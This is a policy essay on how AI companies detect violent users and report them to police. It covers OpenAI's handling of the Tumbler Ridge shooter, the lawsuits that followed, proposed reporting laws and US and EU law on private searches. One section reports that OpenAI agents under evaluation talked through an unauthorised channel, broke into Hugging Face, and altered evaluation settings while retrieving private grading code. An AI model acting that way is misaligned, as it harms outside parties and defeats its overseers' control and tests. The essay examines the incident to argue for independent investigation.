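In 2025 OpenAI reported users to the police if a small team of reviewers found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). O'Leary's letter described a looser rule, which OpenAI restated two months later in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

| | Old threshold | Revised threshold |
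|---|---|---|
| Standard | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Evidence | Reviewers looked for credible and imminent planning | The user need not mention a target, means or timing |
| Difficult cases | A small team trained in OpenAI's rules | Mental health and behavioural experts also advise |
| The account banned in June 2025 | Ban only | Ban and referral, according to OpenAI |

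The standard has hardly changed, but reviewers can now infer a risk from less evidence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun consulting experts on its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that it did so before the shooting. Global News asked when the changes took effect, after the company had left similar questions unanswered. The date matters because OpenAI could have applied the looser rule to users it had already banned for violence if the rule was in force by early February. O'Leary did not mention any such review. A company that changes its threshold should recheck its old cases, at least the few its reviewers found hard to decide.

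Both versions require the risk to be imminent. The attack came eight months after the ban, so in June it was probably not imminent, and the reviewers may have applied their rule correctly. The rule works for a user who threatens to shoot someone tonight, but not for a biological plot, because a plotter might spend months buying equipment and learning to grow a pathogen. The police would have their best chance to intervene during those months, yet a company that waited for imminent harm would not call them. For catastrophic misuse, a better test would be how serious and credible the plan is, with imminence used only to decide how fast to act.

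### How often such decisions are right

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to a company post of 30 October relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company did not break the figure down by country or outcome, or give figures for earlier quarters, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new threshold increased referrals or how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027, with updates every six months.

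The number is small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, OpenAI reported about one in every 2.5 million of them over the quarter. The company sends far more reports about child abuse, but an image that matches known abuse material is much easier to judge than a conversation about violence.

The Tumbler Ridge case became known because a user whom OpenAI did not report went on to kill people. The company may have banned many other users over similar conversations who never hurt anyone, and those cases would not normally make the news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users a year alarm reviewers as much as this one did, and that one of them will kill eight people. If a company reports none of them, 999 of its 1,000 decisions do no harm. If it reports all of them, and a police visit would prevent such an attack one time in four, the reports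 save an expected two lives a year, but police also visit 999 people who would have killed nobody.

The same calculation works for a biological attack. If one flagged user in a million would kill 10,000 people, and a visit would again stop one attack in four, each visit saves an expected 0.0025 lives. That is about the same as the 0.002 in the shootings example, because the much greater harm offsets the much smaller chance of an attack. But no police force could make a million such visits, so the company would have to narrow the list first. To set a sensible threshold for reporting, a company or regulator would need to know what users on both sides of it went on to do. OpenAI can count the users its reviewers considered and did not report, but only the police could find out what most of them did next.

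A referral in June also might not have prevented the shooting. Police could have checked whether they already knew the user and whether there were guns in the house, which OpenAI could not learn from a chat log. But they might have visited, found no grounds for an arrest and left.

### The lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California in April 2026. Thirty more suits followed on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had caused them by walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the local school board filed their own suits on 21 September. By November there were 41 suits in total.

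British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) lists eight legal claims, including that the company negligently failed to warn the police, that it let someone it knew to be dangerous keep using its product, and that it publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly.

The failure-to-warn claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A student had told his psychologist at a university clinic that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues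 that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted rather like a therapist for some users, including the shooter.

The comparison has weaknesses. Therapists know their patients personally and see few of them, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read text written by strangers. *Tarasoff* also concerned one identifiable victim. And the case gives little reason to rely on police referrals, because the police were warned about the danger and misjudged it.

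OpenAI first argued that the suits belonged in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. The free speech argument fits the complaints about what ChatGPT wrote better than the complaint that OpenAI did not warn the police, since failing to warn them does not involve publishing anything.

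OpenAI faces these claims partly because its system flagged the user, its staff read the conversations, and it had publicly promised to refer serious threats. A company that made no such promise and did not scan conversations would not have known about the user. If the plaintiffs win, companies may therefore conclude that it costs less not to monitor, unless a law also requires them to.

The lawsuits have made public information that officials could not get by asking. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company did tell the police what it knew about the shooter's accounts. It is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy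 order*).

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had wanted them kept sealed, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and an American law on electronic communications. The judge pointed out that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She withheld the conversations about making weapons and explosives, so the public got a record of the company's decision without the instructions, though this took a lawsuit and almost ten months.

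Other cases may test similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it failed to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers. The state's attorney general is also running a criminal investigation into a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports both.

### Whether the law should require a report

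After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Government of British Columbia (2026) called for Canada-wide standards for AI companies, with clear thresholds for reporting credible risks. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that cases like this show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

A legal duty to report would have several advantages. The public would decide how much risk justifies a call to the police, and every company would apply the same rule. Managers worried about their company's image would be less able to overrule a reviewer. A company that followed the law would have a defence if a user sued over the report. The police would receive warnings they could combine with their own records, which no AI company can search.

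In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) favors making companies disclose more about how they handle such cases over having them report users to the police. Many people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts they would never act on, some because they want help. Those who want help may stop asking for it if they expect to be reported. Sending armed police to someone in a mental health crisis can also endanger that person. Companies would in effect be doing police work without police training or the legal limits on police.

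A further objection is that companies could send too many reports. Fear of fines makes banks report weak suspicions, and it could do the same to AI companies. If a service with 500 million users reported one user in 10,000 each year, it would send 50,000 reports. Almost all would concern harmless people, and the police could miss the real threat among them.

These objections weigh most heavily against a broad duty to report any sign of violence. A narrow duty would apply only after trained reviewers had found a credible plan to cause mass casualties, which should happen far less often. Unlike the EU's vague duty to report threats to life, it would define the danger and require companies to report to one specialist agency, which could also advise on doubtful cases. A company might describe a conversation to the agency and name the user only if the specialists thought the danger was real. Reviewers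 at OpenAI who disagreed about the June account could then have had an outside opinion within a day.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would give companies that run large social media platforms and major AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly, and it would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce that duty. Companies would need safety plans and could face fines of many millions of dollars. The bill would also require crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

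However, that account of the bill mentions no duty to call the police, which is a different requirement from having a crisis protocol. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. A company could therefore have a crisis protocol and still make the decision OpenAI made in June 2025. Any compulsory reporting would also raise constitutional questions, since Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the right to be secure against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

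MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 5 December, with amendments due in the new year. The article describes a debate dominated by an age limit for social media and the definition of hate speech. British Columbia's request for a clear reporting threshold may be overlooked.

The main lesson of Tumbler Ridge is that a company should not decide alone when a user's plans are a matter for the police. OpenAI detected the user, which is usually the difficult part, and had people read the conversations. It then applied its own threshold, and nobody outside the company could question the decision because they did not know about it.

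### When the customer is a state

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the company might have contacted the state. A state can also be the customer whose conduct is in question.

In August 2025 The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

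Smith wrote that the investigators had not looked at the customer's content, because Microsoft respects its customers' privacy. They relied on the company's business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These contained evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A cloud company can therefore learn a good deal about a customer without reading stored content. Information about storage volumes, locations and services is much more useful when there is a specific allegation to check.

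Journalists with sources inside the Israeli military, not Microsoft, made the discovery and told the company where to look. Microsoft's earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. Employees had also protested against the contracts for months. Similarly, Reuters journalists, not AWS, uncovered a Chinese university's use of restricted chips. Nobody knows how many other government customers break similar rules without being exposed by a leak.

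Cutting off the services did not end the surveillance programme either. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A state has more money and alternatives than almost any other banned customer.

Still, Microsoft enforced its rules against a valuable government client, which counts against the idea that private security always serves whoever pays for it. Microsoft acted late and under public pressure, and it kept other contracts, including cybersecurity work for Israel. But an Israeli state agency would have been even less likely to stop an Israeli intelligence unit.

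Anthropic wanted assurances from the US Department of Defense that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and retaliated by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its contracts.

Two courts reached different conclusions about designations made under separate laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October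 to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government has a serious argument, because voters choose the people who run the armed forces but not Anthropic's managers. A commander who depends on a model has reason to worry if a company can change or withdraw it during an operation. A provider uses the same power to cut off a terrorist, so it is hard to let companies do that without also giving them this power over the military.

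But the government was acting as both customer and regulator. It disliked a supplier's conditions and responded with a security measure. Other AI companies that want military contracts may now be slower to set conditions of their own. Lister and Jones objected to the same conflict of interest in police commissioners who both buy security services and regulate the market for them. If a state monitored AI use, an independent body such as a court or a parliamentary committee would have to oversee the state's own use, because the monitoring agency would have strong reason not to examine it.

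### When the provider is the source of the danger

Monitoring customers does not help when the danger comes from the company's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer had ordered the attack, so this was a loss of control rather than misuse, but it raises the question of who monitors the providers themselves.

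METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

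On 19 July, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research machines, according to a company statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). The five agents changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and METR's investigation gave the public details that a company might have preferred to leave out. Outside investigators like METR can work quickly and understand the technology. But METR has no legal power to demand records or question employees under oath, so it can investigate only as far as a company allows. A company with more to hide might not allow an investigation at all.

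California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegation. Through the suit, the state can seek internal documents and testimony about what OpenAI's staff knew before the evaluation began.

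Investigators need a right to see a provider's records that is guaranteed before an accident happens, like the access air crash investigators have to flight recorders. METR's researchers could then examine the logs within days without OpenAI's permission, and prosecutors could use the findings if they suspected negligence. Such access would also help with incidents that nobody outside the company would otherwise notice. Hugging Face was attacked and could inspect its own systems, but if the agents had attacked only OpenAI's research machines, OpenAI alone would have held the evidence.

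## Court decisions on private searches made for the state

When an AI company reports a user to the police, a court may have to decide whether anyone searched that user unlawfully. In the United States, much depends on whether the company scanned the conversation for its own reasons or for the government. Courts have worked out the rules mainly in cases about child abuse images, and none of the decisions below concerns a company that monitors AI use.

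### Private searches and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to read someone's private files, and a judge grants one only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. If police search without a warrant, a court may suppress what they find, so that prosecutors cannot use it at trial. The court may also suppress later evidence that the unlawful search led to.

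These limits bind only the government. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit traced the rule to a 1921 case in which a private party stole incriminating papers and gave them to the government. The Supreme Court disregarded the theft because no official had taken part in it.

Police may also repeat a private search without a warrant, but they need one to go beyond it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx workers opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called drug agents, who looked inside without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because the agents learned nothing from looking that the workers had not already found. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), some films went to the wrong recipient, who read the labels on the boxes but could not make out the pictures. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector, and the Court ruled that they had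 needed a warrant.

### When a company becomes a state agent

A private party is a state agent if its search counts as the government's own. The Supreme Court has never set a clear test for this, so the regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, have developed several, which *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the searcher meant to help the government rather than serve its own purposes. The First Circuit weighs similar factors, including how much control the government had. In the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, a company is a state agent if it performed a public function, if the government compelled the search, or if the company and the government worked together closely enough.

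The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) applied the idea to NCMEC, the non-profit that receives companies' reports of child abuse images. AOL's filter had flagged one of four images attached to Walter Ackerman's email. AOL blocked the email, closed his account and sent a report to NCMEC, which opened the email and all four attachments. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, concluded that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent. Congress had made NCMEC solely responsible for the reporting line and required it to forward every report. NCMEC had also searched more than AOL had, since AOL's staff had not looked at any of the files. If Congress created a similar body to receive reports of suspected bioterrorism, that body would probably count as a governmental entity or agent too, even if it were legally a charity.

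Courts have usually treated the technology companies themselves as private parties. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. William Miller* (2020), Google's software had flagged and reported two images in a Gmail account without human review. The court held that Google was not a state agent, because federal law required it to report abuse images it knew about but not to look for them. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for scanning. Lu calls that statement conclusory. An AI company could probably make the same claim easily, since a mass poisoning planned with its model would ruin its reputation.

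A provider would be in a weaker position if an agency gave it a suspect's name and asked it to search his conversations. American authorities make such requests to banks, but the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's transaction records. That ruling also explains why the state can require banks to monitor payments without making every review an unlawful search. Conversations with an AI model are more like letters than bank statements, so courts might strike down a law copied from banking.

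### What only a machine has flagged

Even if the company is not a state agent, police may need a warrant to open what it sends them. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need one for files that software has matched to known abuse images but no employee has viewed.

In Wilson's case, Google's hash matching flagged four email attachments, which nobody at Google or NCMEC opened. A San Diego officer opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. Officers then found a drive with thousands of abuse images, and Wilson received an 11-year sentence. The Ninth Circuit threw out the conviction because the officer had looked at files that no Google employee had seen and had learned what they showed, which Google's report did not describe in any detail. A California appeals court had upheld the same search the year before.

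The Sixth Circuit had taken the opposite view in *Miller*. It reasoned that hash matching is so accurate that an officer who opens the file learns nothing new. The Fifth Circuit agrees, and the Eleventh Circuit did too in *United States v. Richard Brillhart* in July 2026. In that case, a Google employee had already judged an identical file, and the court thought a computer was less likely than a person to confuse two images.

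The Second and Fourth Circuits agree with the Ninth. They compare a digital file to a sealed container and point out that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. In *United States v. Maher*, the Second Circuit held that a person does not lose privacy in an unopened file because a Google employee has looked at someone else's copy of the image.

The Eleventh Circuit's argument is persuasive for exact copies, but the tool at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026) also flags videos that are slightly altered or only partly match a known one. The judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a substitute for a person's review, and they declined to do so.

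An AI company's classifier is even further from an exact match, because it estimates whether new text is dangerous, and usually no person has judged that text before. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search must involve a human. Police would therefore be taking a legal risk almost anywhere in the country if they read a conversation that only a classifier had flagged.

The company can remove most of that risk by having an employee read the conversation first, as OpenAI's reviewers did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The police could then read the same passages, though not the rest of the account. In FindLaw's *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers*, a March 2026 decision, Google had matched 156 files and opened 31. The Fourth Circuit ruled that a detective searched unlawfully when he opened at least three of the others.

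### Warrants and proof

The warrant requirement is rarely a serious obstacle in child abuse cases. Gorsuch was confident that police would "struggle not at all" to get a warrant, Courthouse News reported, and the Second Circuit thought a hash match might well establish probable cause.

A classifier's alarm is much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, an AI service with a billion users, fewer than 1% of the people still flagged after a second review were dangerous. Courts do not set a percentage for probable cause, but few judges would approve a search with a 1% chance of finding a plotter. To justify a search, the company would have to explain what the user wrote and why it alarmed a specialist. Police can act without a warrant in an emergency. That would help if an attack seemed hours away, but not if a user was slowly learning to grow a pathogen.

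Prosecutors may also have to prove that the detection software works. In *Lowers*, they offered no evidence of how often Google's tool made mistakes, and the court refused to rely on findings from other cases. The Sixth Circuit instead left it to the defendant to show that the tool was unreliable, which is hard if the tool is secret. EPIC's *United States v. Miller*, from a privacy group that took part in the case, objects that neither Google nor the government had produced the underlying algorithm. An AI company might have to choose between describing its classifier in court, which could help others evade it, and letting a prosecution fail.

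An unlawful search does not always ruin a case. Lowers's conviction stood because police had found the evidence against him months later, after several other steps, including a phone search he had agreed to. In Johnson's case, a detective opened a few videos without a warrant and then applied for one, but a magistrate judge told him he did not need a warrant. The D.C. Circuit let prosecutors use the evidence because the detective had relied on that advice in good faith.

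These rulings determine what police may do with a company's findings. They are not evidence that scanning catches most offenders or spares most innocent people. People whom a company wrongly reports rarely stand trial, so they rarely get to challenge the search. For example, the police cleared the San Francisco father whom Google reported, so he had no trial.

### The effect of a duty to search

American law therefore gives lawmakers who want usable evidence a reason to leave AI monitoring voluntary. A company that chooses to monitor its users can scan everyone's conversations without suspicion or a judge's approval. If Congress ordered the scans, the Fourth Amendment might apply, and scanning every user could hardly meet the usual requirement of a warrant based on probable cause. Defendants could then ask courts to suppress the results. But voluntary monitoring gives users the fewest protections,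 and nobody can force a careless company to do it.

The exact wording of a law can decide the matter. Suppose a user asks a model how to make a virus spread more easily. A classifier flags the question, an employee reads it, and the company tells the police. The events are the same under each of these invented laws, but the legal result may differ:

| Wording of the law | Likely result |
|---|---|
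| "A provider that learns of a plan to make a biological weapon must report it." | The company searched for its own reasons, so prosecutors can probably use the conversation |
| "A provider must scan all conversations for plans to make a biological weapon, and report them." | The government compelled the search, so the company is probably a state agent and the evidence is at risk |
| "Nobody may sue a provider over an attack if it scanned all conversations for such plans." | Unclear, because the law rewards scanning without requiring it |

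Congress chose the first approach for child abuse images, and the statute adds that companies need not "search, screen, or scan" for them.

A court might still uphold the second law. Officials may screen every airline passenger without suspecting any of them, because the danger is great and the search is limited. The government could make the same argument for scanning AI conversations for signs of weapons of mass destruction, but a metal detector reveals far less about a person than a year of conversations does. Having evidence excluded may also matter less than usual in cases of catastrophic misuse, since police who seize a pathogen have prevented the attack, although the plotter might go free if the trial collapses.

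### Three designs for cloud companies

Lu, then a student at Stanford Law School, applies these rules to companies that rent out computing power. The analysis suggests different answers for three kinds of duty.

A duty to report known misuse is the safest option under the state-agent tests. It resembles the child abuse statute, and cloud companies already forbid malicious use in their terms. The US government's proposed cloud rule was roughly similar. It required reports on certain foreign customers' training runs but no active scanning. However, a company can avoid a duty to report known misuse by not looking for it.

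Reporting computing totals would probably be lawful as well. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that callers have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial, which the telephone company records for its own business. The court distinguished these numbers from the contents of the call. Lu expects courts to treat the amount of computing a customer buys like the dialled numbers. But courts might examine a reporting requirement more strictly if a company also had to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously, because it would then be reporting an opinion rather than a fact.

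The third design, a duty to inspect encrypted customer data, is the most vulnerable to a court challenge. Cloud companies promise not to look at this data, and they sell confidential computing that prevents them from doing so. If they began to inspect it only because a new law required it, they could hardly claim to be acting for their own purposes. Customers who encrypt their files also have a good claim to privacy. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encrypting a text is like writing it in a foreign language, which has never given anyone a right to stop the police from reading it. His critics reply that encryption is more like a lock, because a person can learn a language but cannot work out a strong key.

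Unlike a cloud company, a model provider already scans text and can cite its own reasons for doing so. That would help under the tests that focus on motive, but it might not in the Sixth Circuit, where legal compulsion alone can be enough to make a private search count as the state's.

### Whether a back door is compelled speech

Lu also argues that the First Amendment bars the government from making cloud companies build back doors into their encryption. American courts have treated some computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Lu contends that a cloud company's encryption likewise expresses its commitment to privacy, and that a back door would force the company to convey the opposite message. If so, the government would have to show that the requirement was narrowly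 tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks it would fail because a back door would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous projects, and the people running those projects could add their own encryption.

The best reply is that a back door performs a function rather than expressing an idea. The professor in *Junger* wanted to publish code for people to read, whereas no customer reads the code that unlocks a cloud company's servers. A company could also still tell customers that it opposes the law and has to obey it. If a product became speech whenever its maker advertised the values behind it, a carmaker that celebrates speed could challenge a cap on its cars' speed on free speech grounds. This reply seems stronger than Lu's argument, though Lu's point about exposing every customer would still count against the law under the Fourth Amendment. Apple raised the free speech argument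 in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never ruled on the argument.

### European law

The EU restricts compulsory monitoring more directly. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice relied on a similar ban in an earlier law to reject an order that would have made a Belgian internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music.

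The ban still allows specific duties. In 2019 the same court ruled that national judges could order Facebook to remove copies of a post that a court had found defamatory, including versions with equivalent wording, as long as Facebook did not have to assess them itself. By analogy, a government might be able to require a company to block a listed jailbreak, but not to search all its users' conversations for anyone who might be planning an attack. It is unclear how far the ban protects a chatbot, which writes its own answers instead of just storing or passing on what users write.

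EU and US law differ most on voluntary monitoring. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies, but European privacy law does, so companies have needed a temporary exception to scan private messages even for child abuse. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against a proposal to extend the exception, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and it lapsed on 3 April. According to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to*, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning.

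EU governments gave final approval to a new version of the lapsed exception on 23 July 2026, and it will run until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). At Parliament's insistence, it excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. France voted for the text so that reports could resume, but stated its "serious concern" that the wording of this exclusion is very broad, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026).

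The new exception covers only child sexual abuse and grooming, so a messaging company could not rely on it to scan for plans to build a weapon. Conversations with an AI model may fall outside these rules, because the rules concern messages between people. The AI provider would still have to justify its scanning under the EU's general data protection law, whether or not a government had asked for it.

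## Official reviews of state surveillance for rare attacks

States that watch for terrorists face much the same problem as AI companies, because both must find very few plotters among millions of innocent people. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has examined two such surveillance programmes. The Board is an independent agency with five seats, of which one party may hold at most three, and its members can read classified documents. It found one programme nearly useless against terrorism and the other valuable.

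### Bulk telephone records

From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) used Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said, and the agency kept them for five years. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable grounds to link it to terrorism. They could then retrieve the number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one further round of contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would retrieve about a million numbers.

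Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. The intelligence agencies responded with a list of 54 counterterrorism successes to which either this programme or the second one, known as Section 702, had contributed. Twelve involved the phone records. For PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the Board went through those twelve cases and asked what the records had achieved in each, and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting the records of particular suspects. Some cases fell into more than one category:

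| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped to rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The agencies had chosen the twelve cases themselves, so these were presumably their strongest examples.

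The most famous case was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when somebody in the United States emailed him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI used a national security letter, a demand for records that doesn't require a judge's approval, to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver. It began watching his home around the clock within about a day of the emails. Agents followed him to New York, where he learned of the investigation, partly from an imam they had questioned. He gave up the plan, and the FBI arrested him a week after he flew home. The bulk phone records contributed one previously unknown number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI had already identified.

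The only suspect the records arguably uncovered was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, whose phone number had an indirect link to a Somali number the NSA was tracking. A court convicted him in 2013 of sending money to the terrorist group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI had investigated him before.

The Board also concluded that the programme was illegal. Section 215 let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, and the Board did not accept that everybody's calls could be relevant. Three members supported the report's conclusions and two disagreed, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. Dice (2014) reported that the White House also rejected the criticism.

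Defenders of such a programme can argue that seven years is too short a trial. A programme that uncovers one plot a decade on average has about a 50% chance of finding none in seven years (e<sup>−0.7</sup>). But the Board also examined what happened when analysts used the records, and found that the FBI had nearly always obtained the same information by ordinary means. In early 2015 the Board still listed its advice to end the programme as "not implemented", according to Common Dreams (2015). Congress voted to end the programme that June.

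The result applies best to proposals for collecting every cloud customer's computing records, which, like phone records, lack content. Conversations with an AI model can reveal intent, so a state that collected all of them might do better than the NSA did with phone records, but it would also intrude much more on people's privacy. The Board took the cases that the operator was proudest of and asked what would have happened without the programme. The same method would work for state collection of computing records or conversations, and for companies' own monitoring.

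### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies target individual foreigners abroad and compel American communications and cloud companies to hand over the targets' messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. A special court reviews the agencies' rules once a year but does not approve each target. Agencies cannot target Americans, but they do collect messages Americans send to targets and can later search them for an American's name.

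In 2014 the Board concluded unanimously that the programme would be "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because it cannot follow everything an American says. In a 2023 report that only a majority of members endorsed, the Board found that the programme made the country safer but posed serious risks to privacy, especially through searches for Americans, as Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023) explains. The Board recommended renewing the programme on condition that a judge review each search term for an American, Fortune (2023) reported.

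PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) again favours the programme. Information that the NSA collected under Section 702 appeared in 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025, up from 59% the year before. This measures how much officials use the programme, not how often it changes outcomes. The report also mentions threats to life and infrastructure that officials averted partly through searches for Americans, but much of the detail is classified. The public therefore has better evidence for the Board's verdict against the phone records programme than for its verdict in favour of Section 702. Neither review could count the plots that a programme missed.

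The Board itself has also weakened. President Trump removed three members in January 2025, and by April 2026 only one member remained. The Board's staff wrote the latest report, and no quorum voted on it.

Still, the Zazi case suggests why targeted collection does better. The NSA was already watching a courier it knew to be dangerous, so a stranger who asked him about explosives stood out. But this approach needs a known suspect to start from. A lone American who learns from an AI model how to grow a pathogen, and never writes to anyone under surveillance, would not appear in Section 702 data, and the model provider might be the only one with a chance to notice.

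### Improper searches and how they came to light

The FBI has repeatedly broken the rules on searching data collected under Section 702, a programme Congress created to watch foreigners. A search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or, in some circumstances, evidence of a crime. Violations peaked around the end of 2020, when FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that the Justice Department judged improper, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The Brennan Center's *Civil Liberties Advocates’ Statement on PCLOB Section 702 Report* (2023) cites the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's finding that improper searches related to civil unrest in the United States "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021.

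The FBI then tightened its procedures, and in 2024 Congress wrote many of the changes into law. Staff now need approval before they search for an American, and the Justice Department audits every such search. Searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Between April and November 2024, 98.5% of searches followed the rules. At that rate, about 110 of the searches in 2025 would have broken them.

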